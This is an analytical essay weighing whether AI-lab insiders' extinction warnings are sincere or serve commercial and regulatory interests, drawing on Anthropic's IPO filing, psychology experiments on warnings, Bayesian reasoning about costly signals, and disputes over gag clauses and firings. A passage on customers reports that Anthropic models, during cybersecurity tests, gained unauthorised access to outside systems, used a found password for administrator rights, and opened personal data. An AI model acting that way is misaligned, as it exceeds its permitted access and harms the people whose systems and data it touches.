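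The speakers' sincerity has almost no bearing on any of this. When an alignment researcher frightens a senator, the senator's staff usually write the bill, with advice from company lawyers whose fears may be quite different. Complying with it costs a small rival just as much whether or not the researcher was sincere.

### Attention and present harms

Other critics hold nearly the opposite view of regulation. Seymour, in Internazionale's account, argues that unfounded threats divert regulation and opposition from existing problems. Employers can use the prospect of automation to hold down wages even where machines can't yet do the work. Data centres consume water, energy and materials, and could become useless if the investment bubble deflates. Criminals can use poorly protected systems for fraud and blackmail. Marx also regards the companies' environmental damage as a greater threat than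 rogue AI.

Critics therefore claim that the same warnings both bring about regulation and prevent it. Both claims can be true if fear produces rules about hypothetical future systems, which burden newcomers, while rules about wages, water and energy, which would burden incumbents, never get written. A critic needs evidence for both parts of this explanation, and one law that passed and another that didn't are not enough.

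The complaint about distraction was prominent in 2023. That June, Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of the preoccupation with extinction, questioned how much serious attention such worries deserve, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). The editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. An essay on Schneier on Security (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, used the historian David C. Brock's phrase "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) applies the phrase to existential risk and adds that stories about such risk redirect resources and consolidate control.

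Researchers have tested only one part of the charge by experiment, the claim that extinction warnings distract from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Reading about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias.

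That is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and extinction uses it up. It shows little about institutions, because a congressional committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend the same afternoon on data centres, even if survey respondents can be very concerned about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that weighs the experiments against a contrary argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion and leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' agendas.

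*To Be, Or Not To Be?* gives an example of dramatic fears distorting the agenda for a European law. The case concerns "emotion AI", software that claims to read people's feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, and campaigners had to push legislators towards the harms the software was actually causing. They succeeded, so the distraction was reversible. Emotion AI isn't superintelligence, however, and nobody has shown that extinction warnings have had the same effect on a particular law.

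Branko Marcetic makes a stronger accusation in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He is concerned with the harm caused when people believe AI is more capable than it is. Exaggerated claims have encouraged its use in war and health care, and people who don't know the technology well are more likely to accept its output when it is wrong. If extinction warnings add to that impression of competence, they would do harm even if they drew no attention away from other problems. This is plausible, though someone who fears that AI will deceive its overseers is not recommending that hospitals trust it.

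People who call extinction warnings a "distraction" are also assuming that the future danger is small, since nobody says that a warning about a serious danger distracts from a minor problem. *Big bang, low bar*, a philosophical reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. One can accept this and still think that legislators are dividing their time badly.

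People can fear AI and also oppose the companies. On the day Coxon resigned, Garrison Lovely wrote in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) that AI poses existential risks and that managing them means taking on the industry's concentrated power. He uses "existential" broadly enough to include extreme disruption of the labour market. Even so, he and Seymour, whose Jacobin articles appeared eight days apart, have much the same opponent but opposite views of the danger.

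Jones worries instead that constant talk of doom makes the public less able to recognise the serious risks he thinks rogue AI could pose, including through biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. If he is right, the hype also harms the people trying to warn about real dangers, and their sincerity makes them more likely to keep raising false alarms.

### An industry that believes itself

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball offers an explanation that assumes the speakers are sincere. He argues that Silicon Valley has spent years cultivating a myth about brilliant men who create technologies beyond ordinary understanding. The myth drew on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and it met little resistance because politicians and journalists are poorly equipped to question technologists. It worked so well, he writes, that its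 creators "now seem to believe" it. In his view, they infer that AI must be extraordinarily dangerous because people as extraordinary as themselves have made it.

Ball's complaint about the press is easier to check than his theory about what insiders think. He notes that journalists covering Coxon and Hubinger assumed that the people making the technology must know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Journalists were choosing who counted as an expert, and they kept choosing people from the industry. The probability of extinction depends partly on whether governments would respond in time, how biological weapons work, and how likely a civilisation is to collapse. Building a language model teaches a person less about these subjects than about training runs.

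Bender's objection matters more if the insiders are sincere, because an interviewer who is visibly moved by a frightened engineer may treat the engineer's conviction as knowledge. Palisade's series consists of this kind of testimony, and it can leave viewers with a strong impression of the speakers' feelings but little sense of how they know what they claim.

In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026), the technology writer Om Malik points out that a *mythos*, in ancient Greek, was a story that a community received and lived inside, whereas *logos* was a claim that people could examine. He takes Anthropic's choice of Mythos as a product name as an invitation to believe without checking. The name is weak evidence for that, and the list of software vulnerabilities was a claim that people could check. Malik has better evidence when he quotes Amodei describing the arrival of powerful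 AI as an "inevitable" rite of passage. Ball also singles out the idea that technical progress is close to a law of nature. That idea is the most convenient part of the story for a company that intends to keep building, because it excuses the company for doing so. Irving, one of Palisade's interviewees, rejects it but still holds the fear.

Ball's theory also has some difficulty with dates, because the fear of superintelligence is older than the chatbots it is supposed to sell. Jacobin's article recounts that such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind. Many founders held the belief before they had any products. Ball could answer that a new laboratory also has to attract donors and recruits, and that a mission to save humanity appeals strongly to both. In that case the belief and the pitch would have developed together, and even the people involved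 would find it hard to say which was supporting the other.

Proof that insiders are sincere wouldn't count for or against this claim, because they would be sincerely afraid whether they believed a myth or had carefully examined evidence that was frightening. A critic who makes both this claim and the claim of pretence is impossible to refute, because any insider's fear can be dismissed as either an act or a delusion. To support Ball's version, a critic would need evidence that distinguishes a myth from a well-founded fear, such as evidence that insiders keep the same estimates whatever happens in the laboratory, or that people with the same technical knowledge but no ties to the labs are much calmer.

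## Whether extinction warnings help AI companies

People who say that extinction warnings are good for business seldom specify how. An AI company needs customers, investors, recruits and laws it can operate under, and a warning that helps with one of these may hurt another. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 added a good deal of evidence about investors. There is less evidence about customers, and much of it comes from experiments on quite different products.

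### Customers

If extinction warnings work as advertising, people who hear them should conclude that AI can handle their work, and more of them should buy it. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, thinks this is a terrible way to sell anything. He imagines a door-to-door salesman from the Cursed Microwave company, whose ovens cook perfectly but leave the whole family unable to work again and have a 2% to 25% chance of destroying the human race. Smith would show the man out and call the FBI. The percentages come from leaders of AI labs. Sam Altman once put the risk of extinction at about 2%, and Dario Amodei has repeatedly put the chance that AI goes disastrously wrong at 25%.

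Smith is more bothered by the promise of unemployment, though. He calls the extinction part of the pitch by far the less insane of the two, because he sees the labs as offering a safer version of a dangerous product and supporting rules that would reduce the danger. He thinks their fears are sincere, and he expects the public to welcome their support for safety measures. He thereby concedes part of the critics' argument, since a lab can gain from warning about a danger if customers come to think its rivals are worse.

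The microwave comparison also has a weakness. A family can avoid the microwave's danger by not buying it, but cancelling a Claude subscription doesn't make the customer safer from a superintelligence, because one customer's money makes almost no difference to whether anybody builds it. A person could therefore believe the warning and keep paying for the chatbot without having taken the warning as an advertisement.

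Business customers have more immediate risks to worry about than extinction. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks, but these incidents would probably put off a bank's head of security more than a forecast about the 2030s would.

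Years of warnings have not driven customers away. Anthropic's revenue rose from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same months of 2026 (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026), which makes a large deterrent effect unlikely. The growth doesn't show that the warnings attracted anyone, because the product also became much more useful over the same period. The L.A. Times connects the growth with Claude Code, the company's programming tool (*Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026).

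Anthropic's finance department seems to have regarded public alarm as harmful to the company. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*, CNBC had heard before the prospectus came out that it would list public hostility to AI and data centres as a key risk to the business. Some of that hostility is about data centres rather than extinction. Still, a company that believed fear was winning over the public would be unlikely to tell investors that public hostility was a key risk.

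### Experiments on warnings

Psychologists have two rival theories about how a warning affects a product's appeal. In the "tainted fruit" theory, people want the product less because it might harm them. In the "forbidden fruit" theory, they want it more because they feel that someone is trying to restrict their freedom and they want to assert it. Psychologists call this second reaction reactance.

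Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested the theories on violent television in 1996, in three experiments that Wren summarises in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*. In the first, warning labels increased interest in violent programmes, especially when the warning came from the US Surgeon General. In the second, the effect was particularly strong in people who scored high on a questionnaire about reactance, which asked, for example, whether they tended to disobey instructions. In the third, a label that said the film contained some violence and advised viewer discretion raised interest more than one that only gave the information about violence.

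These results are about the closest laboratory psychology comes to showing that warning of danger can attract customers, but they apply poorly to AI. The labels increased interest by giving people advice they could defy. When Evan Hubinger says that AI could kill all humans, he isn't telling anyone to stop using Claude, so a customer has nothing to rebel against. His statement is more like the label that only gave information. The most effective warning also came from an outside authority, whereas the labs are warning about their own product.

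Bushman and Stack measured interest, but a company needs sales. Bushman (1998), in *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, measured both interest and choice by offering 360 students full-fat, reduced-fat and fat-free cream cheese. He assigned the students to three equal groups. One group saw labels giving the percentage of calories from fat, another saw the same figure with a Surgeon General's warning about heart disease, and the third saw no labels. The students rated how much they wanted to taste each cheese on a ten-point scale, then chose one to eat.

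Students who saw the warning wanted the full-fat cheese about as much as students who saw no label. They wanted it slightly more than students who saw only the fat content, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both labelled groups chose lower-fat cheese than the unlabelled group, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. Bushman concluded that warnings may make people want unhealthy products more, but his data better support the conclusion that the warning changed which cheese students chose without changing how much they wanted the full-fat kind.

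An extinction warning could likewise make AI fascinating without increasing subscriptions. But Bushman's students also had fat-free cheese on the table, and he thought warnings might change behaviour most where people have a cheap and reasonably satisfactory alternative. A customer frightened by one frontier lab will find its main competitors building much the same thing. Loss of control over a superintelligence is also a less familiar risk than heart disease, and it would affect more people than the buyer.

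In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction, headlines about existential risk from AI also raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe, which bears on whether the warnings work as advertising. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real news in the style of the *New York Times*. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale among 3,000 Americans in February 2024, and 0.25 points in a study of 4,800 that June. When the June participants answered on a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

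Reading about catastrophe does make people think AI is somewhat more capable of causing one. In the February study, it also raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, though the evidence for this was weaker in June. For the warnings to work as advertising, people would also have to conclude that AI would be good at doing their accounts. The question was also ambiguous, because it asked how likely participants thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Hoes and Gilardi worried that it mixed up likelihood and impact, and they asked about these separately in later studies. Some of the increase may therefore reflect worry rather than a higher opinion of the technology.

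Their second study contains one result that favours critics who say extinction warnings distract from AI's immediate harms. Participants who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance after correction. In the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. A small distraction effect on ordinary readers remains possible, but the result that suggested it did not replicate.

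Parmy Olson's suggestion that people become more persuasive when they admit a weakness rests on psychological research on two-sided messages, in which a speaker concedes an objection and usually then answers it. Hubinger's statement doesn't fit this pattern well, because he conceded the objection and then said his company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Executives come closer to it when they grant that the danger is real and present their own firm as the careful one. Anthropic did this in its prospectus, which set the warning beside a claim to take a different approach from a typical company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

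### Investors

The day before it reported on Palisade's videos, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors about the risks of AI. Anthropic made the filing public on 26 October. In it, the company told prospective shareholders that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company acknowledged this concern exists within its own organisation. Anthropic also wrote that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Mills reports that the risk factors section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing.

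A company that wants to list its shares has to disclose what could go wrong. Shareholders who lose money can sue if it left out something important, so a missing warning can be very expensive, while an unnecessary one costs almost nothing. Lawyers therefore include whatever risks they can think of. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies new listings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists of risks are common. Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes, so the runner-up in Mills's comparison, Quantinuum, evidently reached 50,400 words without mentioning the end of the world.

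An article on the site The State of AI argues that Anthropic's prospectus changed the status of its warnings. For five years, talking about existential risk had been an easy way for the company to stand out from its rivals. In a prospectus, the same warnings are statements of what managers believe could go wrong, for which they are legally liable. The distinction is fair, but companies are mostly held liable for saying too little about risk. Amodei had already publicly put the chance of disaster at 10% to 25%, so if the prospectus had left out extinction, future plaintiffs could have used his statements as evidence against the company. A competent lawyer would have insisted on the warning whether or not Amodei believed his estimate.

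The disclosure is also weak evidence of marketing, because the law more or less required it. But it does count against the suspicion that Anthropic frightens newspaper readers while reassuring investors in its official documents.

Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes that Anthropic also argued in the filing that AI could reshape the world economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity and the internet. Investors could compare that claim with the revenue figures, so they didn't have to infer the product's power from its danger. Serazio's mechanism, in which danger implies historic power, seems more useful for raising money before a company has sales than for a listing on this scale.

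Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had offered. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that they opened at $111.50 on 19 November, then fell to around $99. The opening price valued the company at about $2 trillion. Amodei and six co-founders together owned about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so if frightening people does raise the valuation, Anthropic's leaders have had a very large incentive to do it.

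Anthropic's share sale shows only that warnings of extinction, in the press and then in the prospectus, didn't prevent it. The warnings may have raised or lowered the price, but nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had kept quiet. The Korea Times describes investors as nervous about enormous spending, growing debts and uncertain returns. One analyst thought some buyers just didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research had treated danger as a reason to doubt the business, telling the L.A. Times in September that the immediate issue was what misbehaving models meant for Anthropic's ability to grow.

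SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, is a rough comparison. It went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 trillion. Its prospectus devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risks, while Anthropic's draft devoted about 80 of 261. The comparison can't isolate the effect of a warning, because SpaceX also sells rockets and its founder, Elon Musk, has warned about AI himself. But it suggests that a company can reach a valuation in the trillions without telling shareholders at such length how its product might go wrong.

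OpenAI's behaviour fits poorly with the claim that extinction warnings are advertising. It filed confidentially to go public in June, but by the end of September Altman had signalled that the company wouldn't go ahead while safety risks were mounting, according to the L.A. Times. If danger made shares more attractive, the weeks after the Hugging Face attack would have been a good time to sell them. However, Altman may have had other reasons for waiting, and a company can want its models to be seen as dangerous but still under its control.

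Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, economists may get better evidence by checking how the price moves, compared with the rest of the market, in the hours after an unexpected announcement. They couldn't do this when Jacob Coxon resigned, because Anthropic wasn't yet listed. Amodei spoke of "very real risks" before the opening bell on listing day, but economists can't separate the effect of his remarks from that of the public's first chance to buy shares.

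### Recruits

The argument that warnings help a company is probably strongest for hiring. Few people can train and study frontier models, and some of them would work only for an employer that takes the danger seriously. Former OpenAI researchers concerned about safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Coxon joined it in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI. An employer that dismissed the risk of extinction would have had more trouble hiring the founders or Coxon.

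The same reputation makes such people harder to keep, because staff hired for their fear of extinction will compare the lab's conduct with its warnings. Coxon left after four months and publicly explained why. One researcher's career shows only that the attraction exists. A proper test would need data on who turned down which offers and why, since pay and the chance to work on the best models also attract researchers.

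Critics who accuse the labs of marketing rarely discuss recruitment, perhaps because it sounds less sinister. Recruitment also depends more on sincerity than the other benefits do, because new employees work with safety researchers and can find out fairly quickly whether their concern is real, while investors may never meet them.

### Governments

Regulatory capture requires a company to want rules that favour it and to use fear to get them. Anthropic has asked for rules, and Smith notes that it has spent money lobbying for more government control of AI. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, a hostile opinion piece in the conservative outlet The Blaze, Charles Wilcox (2026) lists the company's efforts to limit exports of advanced chips to China. Amodei lobbied the Commerce Department, wrote a newspaper article and testified to Congress. The company also hired former Biden administration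 officials for its policy team. Wilcox argues that Anthropic has used science-fiction warnings to win restrictions that hurt competitors, and that it casts suspicion on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying Anthropic.

Fewer chips in China would benefit Anthropic commercially by weakening its Chinese rivals, which make many of the open-weight models that undercut its prices. But Wilcox's main example doesn't depend much on extinction. Amodei compared selling the chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, which is an argument about arming an adversary. People could accept or reject that argument whatever they believed about superintelligence. To show that the extinction warnings brought about the rule, a critic would have to find officials who were persuaded by them.

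Anthropic has also had a lot of trouble with Washington. The company warned in its prospectus that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists what that might involve: investigations, selectively applied rules, worse treatment in government contracts, and visa decisions about its staff. Donald Trump had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel". Anthropic said it still expected to continue its political advocacy.

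The costliest of these fights is over military use of Anthropic's models, not extinction. In February Trump announced that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the company conceded the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. Any lost sales would result from the conditions Anthropic attaches to its product, so they shouldn't all be counted as a cost of warning about extinction.

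Danger can also give a government a reason to intervene directly. In June, Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, identified the problem as the government's ability to shut the company down. In October, Anthropic listed the return of export controls on its models among its risks. A firm that tells officials its product may be catastrophic can't easily claim that they weren't warned. Such warnings can also be used against a firm in court. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups allege that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. The labs' own warnings are an obvious first source of evidence for anyone trying to prove that the developers acted knowingly.

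A prospectus is one-sided evidence, however. Lawyers list how politics could hurt a company and have no reason to list how it could help. If fear were about to produce a licensing law that ruined every start-up in the industry, the risk factors would look much the same.

Some politicians want governments to act whatever the labs' motives are. In Britain, Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty on the development of superintelligence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he wrote that the debate ran from fears over "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype" before companies go public, and added, "Either way, governments must now step in." If the warnings were marketing, they would have helped to produce a demand for international control of the product the labs hope to sell. Large companies might later shape such a treaty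 to suit themselves, but relying on that would be a considerable risk.

### Nvidia's interest in calm

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also profits from AI and rejects the extinction warnings. Nvidia's chips do much of the industry's computing, and the company was among the investors that put $26 billion into Anthropic in a private sale alongside the listing. If frightening people raised the value of everything connected with AI, Huang would have nearly as much reason as Amodei to do it.

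A critic can answer that Huang and Amodei have different interests. Nvidia wants to sell chips to as many buyers as possible, so export controls cost it money, and Wilcox names Huang as a champion of the open-weight models that threaten Anthropic. On this account, Huang plays down the danger because alarm would hurt Nvidia's sales, while Amodei plays it up because alarm helps Anthropic's. That may be true, but it replaces the claim that AI companies gain from fear with a more complicated one, that some gain and others lose depending on what they sell and which laws they expect.

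Even this version doesn't fit Altman well. OpenAI and Anthropic sell much the same product to much the same customers, yet by August 2026 Altman was complaining that the industry talked too much about extinction, and a few weeks later he was supporting a slowdown. One can find a commercial motive for each position after he has taken it, but knowing only what OpenAI sold would not have been enough to predict both.

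## How to tell whether a warning is sincere

AI companies gain and lose from fear of AI in so many ways that viewers can't judge a researcher's sincerity by whether the warning benefits their employer. Asking the researcher doesn't help much either, since most pretenders would also say they were sincere.

### What a denial is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, puts a number on how little such a statement proves. In its odds form the rule is:

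odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of the evidence if the speaker is sincere ÷ chance of it if the speaker is insincere)

Statisticians call the quantity in brackets the likelihood ratio. Suppose a viewer gives a speaker a 50% chance of being sincere, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that 90% of sincere speakers would say on camera that their fear isn't marketing, and that 80% of insincere speakers would too. (These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.) The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, so hearing the speaker say this raises the odds to 1.125 to 1, a probability of about 53%.

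Suppose the viewer learns that the speaker once did something expensive that 10% of sincere people would do but only 0.5% of insincere people would. The ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.005, or 20, which raises the probability that the speaker is sincere to about 95%. Such an act is called a costly signal. It is evidence of a belief because it would be expensive for someone who did not hold it. The table also includes a more suspicious viewer, who starts at 10%.

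| What the viewer learns | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker says the fear is not marketing | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% | 11% |
| The speaker took the expensive step | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 95% | 69% |
| The speaker could have taken it and didn't | 90% | 99.5% | 0.90 | 47% | 9% |

The bottom row shows that most sincere people in the example never make the large sacrifice, so a speaker who hasn't made it loses very little credibility.

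If twelve pretenders had agreed on what to say, they would all say it, so their twelve denials would be no stronger evidence of sincerity than one. A viewer can count each denial separately only if each pretender would have decided alone what to say, and if the only two possibilities are that all twelve speakers are sincere or that all twelve are pretending. In that case, if each denial multiplied the odds of sincerity by 1.125, twelve would raise the probability from 50% to about 80%.

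### Cost

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Palisade's interviewees, put about $2 million of equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising OpenAI, his former employer. According to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, he had worked there on forecasting and on evaluating dangerous capabilities, and he resigned because he thought the company was driven by profit and power. After an outcry online and among its own staff, OpenAI backed down and let him keep the equity.

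Someone faking a fear of AI to raise OpenAI's value would be unlikely to risk his own share of that value for the right to attack the company. So his refusal is good evidence against the crudest form of the marketing charge, at least in his case. It is still good evidence even though he kept the money in the end, because he couldn't have counted on an outcry when he refused.

The better objection is that the refusal shows he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI, and people can want that for reasons unrelated to extinction. He had left because of the company's motives. If one insincere person in 25 would refuse such an agreement out of anger at an employer, the likelihood ratio in the example falls from 20 to 2.5, and the undecided viewer ends up 71% confident that he is sincere instead of 95%. The refusal also brought him attention, which is useful to him because he now runs the AI Futures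 Project, which publishes scenarios for the future of AI.

In November 2026 The Washington Post reported on a dispute about the same kind of agreement at Google DeepMind in London. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* gives the history. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising Google for life. The same day Andreas Kirsch posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. Kirsch had publicly sided with Jacob Coxon in September and left DeepMind in October, also over military work. Current staff then checked their contracts, and some found the clause. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some posted an emoji reading "1984".

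Google told staff on 30 October that it would not enforce the non-disparagement clause against people who leave. It has removed the lifetime element from new contracts but not from existing ones, and new employees still may not disparage the company while they work there. British law already voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which roughly means reporting a crime, a breach of the law or a danger to health and safety in the public interest. It isn't clear that a forecast about systems that don't exist yet would count. One anonymous employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause and concluded that it was meant to intimidate people. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes another employee, who said that staff speaking out is often the only way the public learns of harms.

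The clause makes speaking riskier, so people who speak anyway deserve more credence. However, it forbids criticism of Google, and someone can say that AI may kill everyone without mentioning Google. A sceptic could fairly say it would suit a company that didn't mind frightening the public as long as nobody blamed the company. Liguori and Kirsch did criticise Google, but their resignations are evidence of how strongly they feel about military contracts, not extinction.

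OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, is harder to interpret. The Wall Street Journal's account, in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, starts with a 1 September news story claiming that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak and suspected the three of passing design secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to disappear. The company fired them on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

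OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing anything confidential with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the story. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. He says in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that he thinks OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

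Even if he is right, the firings aren't a costly signal in the strict sense, because a sacrifice reveals what people believe only if they see it coming, and Balesni thought he had permission. The three gave better evidence earlier, when they spent their last months at OpenAI pressing for more cooperation between companies on safety. Wang had also signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development. The firings may still have made speaking out riskier for everyone else, since Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. If so, the next OpenAI employee to go on camera will be taking a bigger risk than Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe did.

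Ceron Uribe's video was public by 29 September, two days before the firings. He could have known that OpenAI had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak that Aschenbrenner disputed. Neel Nanda and Mary Phuong work for Google DeepMind, but press accounts of the contract dispute don't say whether either of them signed the lifetime clause. All three current employees took some risk with their careers by speaking under their own names, and none of them is reported to have suffered for it. Geoffrey Irving and Jeffrey Ladish no longer worked for a lab. Kokotajlo is the only one of the six identified speakers known to have put a large sum at risk, and he did it two years before the videos. His sacrifice doesn't show that the other eleven people in the series are sincere. Their lack of a similar sacrifice is only weak evidence against them, since nobody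 is known to have offered them $2 million to keep quiet.

Critics also object to judging people this way. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish article on the DeepMind dispute, notes that employees don't become impartial by criticising their employer. They may misjudge the risk, lack the business context, or disagree with a decision that the company is legally entitled to make. These points are correct, but only the one about partiality bears on sincerity. Making a sacrifice to give a warning doesn't show that the warning is accurate.

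### Record

A warning is less likely to be motivated by money if the person first gave it before there was money in it. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told an interviewer in 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT, that AI was his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

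Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, found the same concern at the start of every lab he looked at. In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, he says that Hassabis and Legg met at a lecture on safety, and that Elon Musk was already talking about his terror of AI when he and Hassabis first met in 2012. When Musk and Altman discussed founding OpenAI in 2015, he says, their early conversations focused on being safer than DeepMind.

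These statements make it hard to believe that a marketing department invented the fear, but they are weaker evidence that it was ever free of commercial use. Mallaby calls the rivalry between OpenAI and DeepMind "a competitive safety thing", and a founder who promises to be safer than a competitor is already using safety to set his company apart. Altman wrote his blog post in the same year as his talks with Musk, so he may have had a laboratory in mind. Legg's remark is slightly better evidence, because DeepMind was already running and he had less to gain from telling people that its goal was dangerous.

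Old statements may also no longer reflect what a person believes. Altman may have believed what he wrote in 2015 and believe something milder now, which would fit his recent complaints that the industry dwells too much on extinction. A record is most useful when it continues unbroken to the present and includes work on the problem as well as talk about it. Some less famous researchers do well by this standard. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on keeping AI reasoning visible before either joined OpenAI. Alex Turner, who recently resigned from Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on how to stop AI from seeking power. Writing a thesis or technical paper isn't an obvious way to raise the value of a company one doesn't yet work for, though it can help a person get a job there.

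### Private speech

If insiders were faking their fear for the public, they should sound less worried in private. Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers sound more worried in private. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he later told *Wired* that "endgame" and "crunch time" were literal quotations from his colleagues at Anthropic, who thought the next year or two would decide humanity's fate.

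This would be strong evidence if outsiders could check it, but Coxon names nobody, and he was explaining a resignation that he wanted other people to take seriously. In a reply quoted in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon had reached such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and in the industry for three years, which is long enough to hear how people talk. Bremmer's doubt is a better reason to question Coxon's judgment of the danger than his memory of conversations.

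Anonymous staff have since described the executives less favourably. Axios interviewed more than two dozen people about the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Wright's (2026) summary of the interviews, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, reports that rank-and-file employees worry that the companies' internal systems are becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and have begun to suspect that their leaders are too intent on winning to care. Coxon heard fear from senior people, while these employees suspect indifference. Both could be right, since executives who are frightened but keep racing may look indifferent to their staff.

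Sözcü reports Kokotajlo as saying that Altman, Dario Amodei and Musk each fear that a rival could become a dictator by being first to build artificial general intelligence, an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. An executive who sounds frightened in private may therefore be frightened of a competitor.

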